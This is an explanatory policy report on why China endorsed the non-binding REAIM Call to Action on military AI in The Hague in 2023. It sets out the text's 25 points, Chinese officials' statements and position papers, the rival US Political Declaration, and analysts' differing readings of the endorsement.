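# China's endorsement of the Call to Action at the 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague

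## What did China endorse in The Hague?

On 16 February 2023 China endorsed the Call to Action, a non-binding statement of 25 points on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and 55 other countries and territories also endorsed it. The statement was the outcome of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a two-day conference in The Hague that the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted. China did not endorse the outcome document of either later summit, in Seoul in 2024 or in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

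### Why the summit took place

Most diplomacy on military AI before 2023 concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces also use AI for many other tasks. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022), an open invitation to run sessions at the summit, covered weapon systems, data analysis, and command and control, as well as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Software that sorts drone footage or suggests targets to a commander can influence who gets attacked, even though it doesn't fire weapons itself. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023), a letter to parliament sent three weeks before the summit, Dutch ministers predicted that AI would be largely decisive for this kind of supporting work.

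The main international talks covered only autonomous weapons. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. According to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the treaty's members then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group produced 11 non-binding guiding principles. Several states wanted a ban, but the group works by consensus, so a single government can block a formal decision. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts that by early 2023 the stalemate had led people to ask whether the talks should move to a forum without that rule, such as the UN General Assembly. Progress since then has been slow. The experts did reach consensus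 in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument, though "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations transcript. Two months later, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a conference in Geneva gave governments until 2028 to "elaborate" an accord.

The Dutch initiative began with a request for more than the summit achieved. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (2019), Koopmans, Van Helvert and other Dutch members of parliament called on the government in April 2019 to work with like-minded countries towards a treaty, or other binding rules, on new weapons with the potential for mass destruction. Two and a half years later the foreign minister answered with a plan for a conference on military AI, set out in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). He wanted to include countries outside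 the traditional like-minded group, because agreements on military AI would be more effective the more support they had.

That choice largely explains why China took part. Dutch officials wrote more bluntly in an internal memo after the summit, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), that binding agreements on military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. If broad support is the priority, a mild text that both Beijing and Washington will accept is more useful than a strict one they would both reject.

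South Korea joined as co-host at the Netherlands' request, but also had its own reasons. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, Foreign Minister Park (2023) cited the nuclear and missile threat from North Korea, South Korea's position as a leading Asian developer of AI, and its record of hosting large security conferences. He also predicted that states that come late to AI would have "natural reservations" about any control that kept them from developing their own technology.

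Around 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, including 80 national delegations, according to the ministers' report to parliament that June, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Companies, universities and campaign groups ran most of the public sessions. Governments, many represented by ministers, held a closed meeting on the second day. The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Ukraine did not attend either, according to the Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023). Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the result.

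### What the 25 points ask of a state

The text, which the Dutch government published as the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), opens with a short preamble. In it the endorsers stress the "paramount importance" of responsible use of AI, "in full accordance with international legal obligations". Sixteen points of shared opinion follow. Only then comes a heading, "Our call to action", with the last nine points beneath it. Sorted by function, the points and their main verbs look like this:

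| Points | Subject | Operative verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5, 7, 8 | Promise, risks and unknowns of military AI | "acknowledge", "recognise", "see a need" |
| 6, 12, 13 | Human responsibility, oversight and training | "note", "will work to ensure", "reiterate", "recognise" |
| 10 | Data | "affirm" |
| 14, 15 | Exchange of practice; developing countries | "promote", "affirm", "recognise" |
| 9, 11, 16 | Cooperation with companies, academia and civil society | "stress", "encourage", "see a need", "invite" |
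| 17–25 | The call itself | "are committed to", "invite", "encourage", "welcome", "support", "call on" |

Seven of the first sixteen points begin with the words "We recognise". A government that endorses such a point accepts a description of the world but doesn't commit to any action. The endorsers recognise that AI could reduce harm to civilians (point 2), that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" its military implications (point 3), and that someone needs to assess the risks of each type of application (point 7). In point 8, they recognise that an army may find itself at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough research and testing. A defence ministry could cite that point to justify either speeding up or slowing down.

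The points on human responsibility go further. In point 6 the endorsers declare that "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This is the closest the document comes to a rule about how armed forces behave, though the endorsers promise only to work toward it. It also concerns who answers for a decision rather than who makes it, so a commander can be accountable for a strike that software planned from beginning to end. Point 12 adds the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The reporter for Courthouse News, an American legal news service, read that clause as a caveat, and it can serve as one. Because people are slow, it could justify either stronger safeguards or less human oversight. Under point 13, personnel who use AI should understand its limits, including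 biases in the data behind it.

The endorsers affirm that states should collect, use, share and delete data in line with international law and applicable national and regional rules. They add that data protection and quality controls, including for training data, should be in place from the early design phase onwards. This wording is fairly specific compared with the rest of the document, but "should" leaves compliance to each government, and the standard varies with national rules.

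In points 14 and 15, the endorsers promote the sharing of good practices between states so that each can better understand the others' national policies, and they want all states, "especially developing countries", to benefit from the opportunities of AI. This addresses Park's worry about latecomers. The text never suggests that a state without military AI should refrain from acquiring it.

Of the nine points in the call proper, five address companies, researchers or "stakeholders" in general, or express support for other people's work. Two address states directly. Point 18 invites them to build knowledge through research, training courses and capacity-building, and to work together. Point 19, quoted nearly in full, invites states "to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible AI". This is the closest the document comes to giving governments a specific task, but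 it sets no deadline or minimum content and doesn't ask them to publish the result or report on it. A state that already had some strategy for military AI could consider the point met on the day it endorsed the call.

The firmest wording in the call is in point 17, where the endorsers say they "are committed to continuing the global dialogue". In point 25, they invite everyone else to join. In practice, a government that accepted the text was agreeing, roughly, to keep attending the talks, make an effort on human accountability and consider writing a national policy.

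### What the text leaves out

The Call to Action does not ban or limit any system or use. It has no provision for verification, the means by which states check on one another in arms control. It also does not define military AI or its own central term, "responsible". The organisers knew that a definition of military AI was missing. In its news release on the day, the Government of the Netherlands announced a Global Commission whose tasks would include clarifying how to define AI in the military domain.

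The text does not mention autonomous weapons or even use the word "weapon". The omission was deliberate, since the Dutch government had said five months earlier, in its invitation to session organisers, that concerns about such weapons belonged in "the appropriate fora", meaning chiefly the CCW. The June letter repeated that REAIM offered no alternative platform for formal decisions on them. A state could therefore endorse the Call to Action without changing its position in the CCW talks, whether it supported or opposed a ban there.

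The Call to Action also does not mention nuclear weapons or the United Nations, although AI in nuclear command and control was a topic of the summit's public sessions. Its closest reference to the UN is a phrase in point 16 about discussions "at the multilateral level". The omission matters for China because its representative, Tan Jian, urged governments at the summit to work through the UN. The Call to Action refers to international law several times in general terms, but it does not name international humanitarian law, the branch that governs conduct in war.

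The Dutch hosts often used the phrase "human control", but the Call to Action does not. The Dutch invitation of 2022 listed a lack of human control among the risks of military AI, and the ministers' letter of January 2023 called meaningful human control essential in the debate on autonomous weapons. The agreed text instead refers more loosely to "human involvement", "human oversight" and humans who "remain responsible". The evidence does not show whether China or the United States objected to the original phrase. According to the June letter, the text grew out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society. The ministers did not name those countries or record who wanted which words.

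In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, told delegates that their efforts differed from traditional arms control and that AI was "much more about risk management". This makes the lack of a ban or inspections in the Call to Action less surprising. But the text lacks detail even as risk management, because the endorsers agree that someone should assess risks without settling who, how or when.

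### Who endorsed it, and what endorsing meant

Countries that endorsed the Call to Action were listed as supporters of a political text and took on no legal duty by doing so. News reports often said that they "signed" it, which suggests a binding treaty. *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, the Government of the Netherlands' web page introducing the list, describes endorsement in modest terms, saying that the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help.

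Press accounts on the day made the commitment sound firmer than it was. Sterling reported that the signatories had committed to keeping their military AI within international law, but in the preamble they only stress the importance of lawful use. Courthouse News described a pledge "to ensure" that humans remain responsible, omitting the words "work to" from point 6. These differences are small, but the exact wording matters when judging whether China, or any other endorser, has broken a promise made in The Hague.

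Sources differ on the number of endorsers. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57, including Palestine, which is presumably why the page refers to "countries and territories". Just Security also gave 57 when it reviewed the summit a month later. This figure is the best supported because it is the only one backed by a list of names. The Dutch memo of April 2023 and the ministers' letter of June give the same count loosely as "more than 50", and the letter refers readers to the government's list for the current status.

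The higher figures date from the day itself. Hoekstra said in his closing speech that "more than 60 countries" had already endorsed, and Sterling reported the same number. Courthouse News reported that 60 had endorsed and another 20 had attended but not yet joined. These figures look rounded, since they add up to exactly the 80 delegations. Neither the minister nor the reporters named the extra countries. Hoekstra probably counted some delegations that had voiced support in the meeting but whose governments never confirmed it. In their June letter, the ministers wrote of countries that had "not yet" been able to join and that the Netherlands would keep involving, which offers some support for this explanation. Such lists do change after a summit. A Coruña had 35 endorsers on the day in 2026, and the running list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later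 reached 45.

Some online summaries wrongly list Russia among the 2023 endorsers. Russia was not invited, and its name is not on the Dutch list. Another error leaves China out. In February 2026 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in a report that drew on Reuters, wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the summits in The Hague and Seoul. This confuses two documents. China did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, which came out of Seoul in 2024, but it did endorse the Call to Action in The Hague. It is the eighth name on that alphabetical list, between Chile and Croatia.

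## How did Chinese officials explain China's position?

Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the Chinese delegation in The Hague and spoke on the summit's second day. Published reports of his speech cover China's general position on military AI, but they don't quote him on why China endorsed the Call to Action. The fullest, Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, doesn't mention the document. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the endorsement in *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), but took that part almost word for word from Sterling's Reuters report. CGTN kept the report's critical remarks about the summit statement and a rival American proposal, but left out its sentence on the reluctance of the United States "and other powerful countries" to accept legal limits.

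### What Tan Jian told the summit

Tan said that military AI affects the common security and well-being of mankind, and that all countries therefore need to respond together. "Common security" is a stock term in Chinese diplomacy for the idea that no state should make itself safer at the expense of others. In a July 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) had already linked military AI to the Global Security Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in April 2022. The foreign ministry was promoting the initiative heavily at the time of the summit. It released a concept paper on it five days after Tan spoke (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 22, 2023*, 2023).

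Under the slogan "AI for good", Tan asked states to put people's well-being first, follow international law and ethics, and respect human dignity and rights. Few governments would object to these principles. China's earlier papers tie the slogan to "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each government apply its own standard.

He was more pointed in opposing "seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". He named no country in the reported remarks, but he was almost certainly referring to the United States. The US was also using the summit to present China as the less responsible power. That same day Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, presented the Political Declaration, a non-binding American text on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. According to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), American officials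 wanted it to highlight a contrast with what one of them called "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China".

Tan also called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice. Much of the early rule-making on AI had taken place in smaller groups. Zhu and Su (2023) named the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a commentary on the summit from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They placed the G7 countries at the core of these bodies, while China had signed up only to the G20's principles. They argued that Washington and its allies were using such forums to build "small circles" that excluded China. Moving the work to the UN would weaken those circles and also reduce the importance of REAIM,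 which was not a UN process either.

Finally, Tan opposed "man-made barriers" in science and technology and defended every country's right to technological progress and peaceful uses. In early 2023 the most important such barrier for China was the set of export controls that the United States had imposed in October 2022 on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. INDSR, a Taiwanese defence research institute, later described AI as the core of the technology war between the United States and China in 2023. The complaint also concerned the Netherlands, the summit's host, because the United States wanted it to restrict sales of the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes and that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Five weeks before the summit, the Dutch government (2023) told parliament that relations with China had become more complex and that the balance between openness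 and protection was shifting.

China had used the phrase "man-made barriers" since at least December 2021, before the October 2022 rules made the complaint more pressing. "Peaceful uses" were relevant to a conference on military AI because the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a targeting system, and Washington justified its controls by the military risk. Tan was in effect arguing that concern about military AI should not justify keeping civilian technology from China.

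### The two position papers

Tan cited two papers that China had submitted to the UN, and they are much more detailed than the reports of his speech. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented both in Geneva at meetings of the CCW, the UN weapons convention.

The first dates from 13 December 2021, when the convention's members opened their Sixth Review Conference. Li called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI, and the first of its kind under the convention, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The text, published as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), has eight headings. Its main demands are these:

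- Countries, "especially major countries", should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, and never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.
- New weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, and states should try to reduce unintended casualties.
- "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, and people should be able to suspend them at any time.
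- Humans bear final responsibility. States should train operators, regulate applications according to category, and avoid using technologies prematurely where the consequences could be serious.
- States should work towards a "universal international regime". Developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI, and states should remove barriers to technology.

The demand for human control is stronger than anything in the Call to Action, but China didn't define "relevant weapon systems", so a government could decide which weapons the rule covers. The word "absolute" also leaves room for interpretation, because a state can seek a military lead without seeking a total one. China also treated countries "developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities" as normal. It asked for restraint in an arms build-up that it expected to continue, and proposed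 no ban or inspections.

The summit's vocabulary posed no difficulty for Beijing, partly because 14 months earlier China had asked states in its 2021 paper to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". When journalists asked about the summit before it began, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy referred them to a position paper. The spokesperson also mentioned the need to avoid "strategic miscalculations" and accidental escalation, the news site Rappler reported.

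Li submitted the second paper on 16 November 2022, at the annual meeting of the convention's members, according to Xinhua (2022). It covers the ethics of AI in general, although the headline of China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) suggests otherwise. Most of China's (2022) requests concern civilian life: ethics reviews, personal privacy, better training data, less biased algorithms and public education. Two demands matter more for military AI: that governments require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans", and that they oppose "exclusive groups" and malicious obstruction of other countries' technology. China wanted an international agreement on AI ethics that fully respected each country's own practices.

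### How the speech compares with the Call to Action

| Subject | Tan's speech | Call to Action |
|---|---|---|
| International law | States should abide by it | Endorsers stress use in full accordance with it |
| Developing countries | More representation and a stronger voice | International exchange, so that they too benefit |
| Forum | The UN as main channel | "The multilateral level", with no mention of the UN |
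| Military advantage | Opposition to seeking absolute advantage and hegemony | A warning that slow adoption may bring disadvantage |
| Access to technology | Opposition to man-made barriers | No provision |

The two texts agree on international law, at least in general terms, but only partly on developing countries. Tan wanted these countries to have more say over the rules. The Dutch government's text refers to them sharing in the opportunities of AI and in exchanges about its risks, neither of which necessarily gives them influence over the rules.

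The sharpest difference concerns military advantage. The warning about slow adoption in point 8 gives every state a reason to hurry, whereas Tan wanted states to hold back. The positions are logically compatible because a government can try to avoid falling behind without trying to dominate. In practice the distinction is hard to maintain, since a rival may see an effort to keep up as an attempt to get ahead. The other half of point 8, on the harm that premature adoption may cause, is close to China's own 2021 wording. Chinese officials could therefore accept the whole point, and nothing in it would stop China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), from modernising.

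The Call to Action differs slightly from China's position on access to technology. Point 23 encourages companies to share good practices, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and limits on proprietary information. This clause covers practices and policies rather than chips, but it allows national security as a reason for withholding information. In 2021, China had objected to "overstretching the notion of national security".

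China thus endorsed a text that omitted three of its main demands: a leading role for the UN, restraint in seeking advantage, and open access to technology. It did not give up these demands by endorsing the text, which doesn't contradict them outright. China had also already recommended to others most of what the text calls for on human responsibility, training and risk assessment.

### What part did the defence ministry play?

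The published accounts of the summit name no Chinese military officer or defence official. Bloomberg reported that the foreign and defence ministers of the attending countries released the Call to Action, but an ambassador headed China's delegation. Other governments sent soldiers and defence officials to speak, including a Dutch general and two Pentagon officials whose remarks Zhu and Su described.

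This doesn't prove that the armed forces stayed away, since a junior officer could have attended without publicity. But Chinese announcements do sometimes mention such people. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Chinese Ambassador to the Netherlands Tan Jian Attends the 106th Session* (2024) notes that defence ministry staff attended when Tan led a delegation to the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague in July 2024.

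The Ministry of National Defense (MND), which speaks publicly for the armed forces, also made no known comment on the summit. Its spokesman, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, could have commented at a regular press conference on 23 February 2023, a week after the endorsement. *Defense ministry affirms commitment to no first use* (Jiang Chenglong, *China Daily*, 2023) covers his remarks on nuclear weapons, and *PLA to resolutely smash any "Taiwan independence" secessionist moves and foreign interference* (China Military Online, 2023) covers those on Taiwan. Neither is a full transcript, so he may have said something about the summit that reporters left out.

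Chinese military diplomats were in Europe around the time of the summit. Major General Yao Qin was a deputy head of the international cooperation office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. On 17 February, the day after the summit, he was in Budapest to discuss the war in Ukraine and relations between Europe and China (Institute for Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Delegation of the Chinese Office for International Military Cooperation*, 2023). On 23 February he led military talks at NATO headquarters in Brussels (NATO, 2023). No source places him or his staff in The Hague, and Beijing probably regarded the summit as the foreign ministry's business.

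This follows the usual division of work, in which diplomats present China's proposals on military AI at international meetings and the MND repeats the main points to the press. The disarmament ambassador, by then Shen Jian, was still setting out China's position in June 2026, at a UN exchange on military AI, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This division also limits what an endorsement by diplomats can show about the PLA.

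### Later statements

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a broad statement of how China wants the world to manage AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) has one sentence on military use, which calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. It covers several of Tan's other themes at greater length. China supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI and wanted a greater voice for developing countries. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which refers to export controls more plainly than Tan's "barriers" did.

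On 30 November 2023, MND spokesman Wu Qian responded to media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI (PLA Daily, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用*, 2023). He neither confirmed nor denied the reports. He cited Xi's initiative and the position papers, asked major countries for prudence, and opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty. He said China was willing to seek consensus on norms that would keep the relevant weapons "always" (永远) under human control. The ministry's English version omits "always", while Jiang Chenglong (2023) rendered the phrase as "absolute human control" in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*. Wu did not mention REAIM or the Call to Action, which China had endorsed nine months earlier.

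The foreign ministry also did not mention the endorsement when it summarised China's record for the UN in April 2025. Its *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) lists the 2021 paper and Xi's initiative as China's contributions. The ministry welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties", which could cover a summit such as REAIM, but did not name any.

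On 11 March 2026 another spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, Jiang Bin, was much more critical of Washington. A reporter had asked him about American demands that technology companies allow the military unrestricted use of their AI, and about the use of AI in US operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published his answer as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Jiang warned that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could lead to a loss of control like the one in the film *The Terminator*. He argued that humans must keep the leading role in military AI and that no state should use the technology to pursue absolute military dominance. He wanted the UN at the centre of governance, as Tan had in 2023.

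The English and Chinese versions differ again. Only the English version includes the demand that all relevant weapon systems be under human control, while the Chinese has the looser principle of human primacy. Jiang Bin didn't mention REAIM in either version, though its A Coruña summit had taken place the month before.

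## How did observers read the endorsement?

Published accounts of the summit report no reason from China for endorsing the Call to Action, so analysts inferred one from the text, the diplomacy around it and China's conduct in other talks. Some saw China's support as a major achievement of the summit. Others thought the text was too mild for any government's support to mean much. The United States released its own text, the Political Declaration, on the same day, and many critics were discussing that document or both, so their comments need to be sorted by which text they address.

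### The American declaration

The Political Declaration, which Jenkins presented on the summit's last day, creates no legal duties either, but it is far more detailed than the Call to Action about what armed forces should do. The first version had 12 guidelines, by Just Security's count. A State Department official told reporters that under one of them, endorsers would agree to involve humans in any use of nuclear weapons, according to Defense One. By November 2023 the United States had removed that provision and cut the text to ten measures. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, later urged it to seek agreement on the nuclear norms it had removed.

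Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the November version with a commentary. Both work at the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the declaration. Its main measures are that states should:

- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons;
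- train personnel to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
- give each system a well-defined use and test it throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Endorsers say they will implement these measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so, while the Call to Action contains no request as specific.

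*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reported that as of 30 October 2023, eight months after the declaration's release, the United States had not announced any supporters. China's absence became visible only in November, when Vice President Kamala Harris said that 31 countries had joined. Wang's report for the South China Morning Post, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, put the number at 45 on 13 November and described China as "notably absent". By May 2024 an official at the U.S. State Department (2024) counted 54 partners, still without China.

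Analysts cited by Wang thought that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. Jenkins said that the United States was open to working with any interested country, but American officials had presented the US declaration as a contrast with China and Russia, which gave Beijing another reason to stay away from it. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found such statements "difficult to view outside the context of Chinese competition" in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute.

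### Was China's inclusion an achievement?

In *What does global military AI governance need?*, Javadi and Onderco (2024), researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam, argued for REAIM by contrasting it with the American declaration. They saw the declaration as a tool for building a coalition around Washington's vision of military AI. They thought REAIM was a better route to global rules because it included companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as states, and because it kept the rivalry between China and the United States out of the discussion. Support for the Call to Action was good evidence of REAIM's breadth, since Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not endorse it.

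Javadi and Onderco also offered an explanation for why the Call to Action doesn't mention the American declaration. In their account, the declaration's launch surprised the organisers, who left the declaration out to signal their distance from it and to keep the support of some states, "notably China". They name no draft, interview or official as the source for this inference, and they qualify it twice with "apparently".

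Timing could explain the omission more simply. The Dutch government had prepared the substance of the summit through regional consultations with other states, as Just Security describes, and could hardly have included a reference to a document that the United States released on the day of the endorsement. If the launch surprised the organisers, they also had little time to plan an omission. They may have had some warning, since American officials briefed reporters the day before and Jenkins announced the declaration in her speech to the summit. But both hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, had endorsed the declaration by mid-November, which fits poorly with the idea that they wanted distance from it.

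The Dutch may still have wanted to protect China's support. They mainly wanted broad backing for the Call to Action, and praise for a rival American text would probably have made it harder for Beijing to endorse it. But there is no sign that anyone proposed a reference to the American text and was refused.

The broad approach also failed to attract some governments that wanted strict rules. Austria, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the Call to Action, and Just Security mentioned them in a March 2023 analysis when asking whether supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons saw REAIM as a help or a threat. The analysis was more cautious about China than Javadi and Onderco were. It left open whether China would help develop the idea of responsible AI or look for other ways to regulate military AI, and noted that Western states and their partners were largely driving the process.

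### How much did the endorsement cost China?

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, took a harder view in a November 2023 article for C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site. She welcomed China's presence in the talks and expected it to be less obstructive than Russia, but argued that it would "only agree to nonbinding instruments and those that are on its terms". Her evidence included China's support that year for both the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit, and its abstention in a UN vote on autonomous weapons. She concluded that China would shape or delay any agreement until the terms suited its ambition for supremacy in military AI.

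That conclusion goes further than her evidence. Neither summit offered a binding alternative, so China's support for two voluntary texts can't show that it would have refused one. A government can also abstain from a vote for reasons other than wanting supremacy. And "on its terms" is a poor description of the Call to Action, which omitted three of China's main demands. It is more accurate to say that China accepted a text that required little or no change in its policy.

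Marijan conceded that neither the United States nor its allies were "too interested in hard laws on military AI". She expected even a forthcoming agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to contain only voluntary measures. The two leaders agreed on less than that. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, quotes the American account of their meeting, which records a shared view that government talks were needed on the risks of advanced AI.

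The American record supports her concession. In the CCW talks, the United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and preferred statements about how existing law applies, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. In October 2025, the U.S. government (2025) told a UN meeting that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive". Reluctance to accept binding rules therefore doesn't distinguish China from the United States, the other leading AI power on the list.

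Marijan answered that voluntary agreements are much easier to maintain among allies. Adversaries in a crisis need clear rules about what is allowed and open channels of communication, and a general promise of responsibility provides neither. This is a good argument for seeking firmer commitments from both Beijing and Washington, but it doesn't show that China endorsed the Call to Action less sincerely than the United States did.

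### Was the text too weak for any endorsement to matter?

Critics who wanted enforceable rules paid little attention to China's motives. Jessica Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the Call to Action had no enforcement mechanism and that its extra language "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". She also warned Sterling, apparently about the same text, that states could develop military AI however they liked as long as they could call it responsible.

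In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, Teeratanabodee (2023), a Singapore-based analyst, was more sympathetic but had similar doubts, objecting that the text contained no trackable plans and did not distinguish logistics software from "killer robots". Companies and civil society groups also had no part in drafting the text, even though it emphasised including them. One proposed remedy was for participating countries to prepare roadmaps towards responsible military AI, so that each country's progress could be reviewed at the next summit. If the endorsers had agreed to this, outsiders would have had a direct way to judge what China did after The Hague.

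Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the Dutch and American texts together. In its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), delivered that March, its advocacy director Mary Wareham said that both accepted the continued development of such weapons as long as it complied with existing law and principles. She feared that they "could facilitate even greater investments in these weapons". She said voluntary measures may appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look active. She called for a treaty, negotiated outside that convention, to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) also criticised both texts as resistance to the momentum towards a treaty. The campaign added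 that releasing them at the same time had kept participants from engaging properly with either.

Several of the harshest remarks applied only to the American declaration:

- Dorsey called it a "missed opportunity" for leadership.
- Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define the "appropriate" level of human judgment that the first version required in AI weapons, as Sterling reported.
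- Stop Killer Robots called it a step back from a proposal that the United States had co-sponsored in the CCW talks, which recognised that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited.
- Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) quotes its senior fellow Michael Klare, who warned that any state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity".

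Klare's warning would apply equally to the Call to Action, but the other three points don't bear on what China endorsed.

The critics were right that the Call to Action had no means of enforcement. Their complaint about autonomous weapons is more debatable, because the organisers had deliberately left those weapons to the CCW. Human Rights Watch would reply that this left them unregulated, since the CCW had proved unable to produce a credible outcome. Human Rights Watch also feared that the two texts would increase investment in military AI. That is harder to assess, because armed forces were already spending more on AI and nobody can observe what they would have spent without the texts.

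India and Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the Call to Action, which suggests that China's endorsement was not a pure formality, even though the text was weak. If endorsement had meant nothing, the two governments would have had little reason to hold back, though their actual reasons are not known.

### A contest over who writes the rules

The commentary by Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi treats the summit as part of a struggle for influence. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published it on 23 March 2023. Zhu was an expert affiliated with the centre and Su an undergraduate at Chang'an University, so their views are not an official Chinese position.

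Zhu and Su argued that the United States, European countries and other developed states use "soft rules", meaning norms and good practices rather than treaties, to build their own advantage. They noticed that speakers in The Hague wanted to regulate how armed forces behave rather than what equipment they have, and considered several possible reasons. One was that nobody had defined the equipment well enough to limit it. Another was that technologically strong states might want to secure their lead before accepting such limits. A third was that whoever developed the language of "responsible AI" first would gain early influence over international rules.

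Zhu and Su concluded from the American presentations at the summit that the United States wanted to become the model for everyone else and so gain authority in rule-making. Diane Staheli of the Pentagon's AI office said that her department had adopted six guiding documents on responsible AI. Her colleague Michael Horowitz presented an updated directive on autonomous weapons as proof of American transparency and leadership.

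American sources give this argument some support. A senior defence official told Defense One that the United States had an opportunity to "get ahead" and establish strong norms. *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards*, a 2025 Breaking Defense commentary by CNAS researchers, urged Washington to lead on military AI norms and use the resulting advantage to pressure Beijing.

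The argument fits the American declaration better than the Call to Action. Zhu and Su report that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, supported the focus on responsible behaviour, so the approach was not purely Western. They mention that more than 60 countries supported the Call to Action but not that China was one of them. If the summit served to entrench Western rules, it is unclear why Beijing backed the result. Chinese diplomats may have wanted to avoid leaving the rules to others, but that is a guess.

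### The dispute over transparency

The two sides' most concrete disagreement was over what China had published. Before the declaration was launched, the senior defence official told reporters that neither China nor Russia had "stated publicly what procedures they're implementing" to make military AI safe. Zhu and Su replied that the United States had better technology and more experience managing and using AI, so its armed forces would write rules sooner than others, including those of its allies. They argued that the official had deliberately ignored this, and that the accusation made cooperation between the two countries harder.

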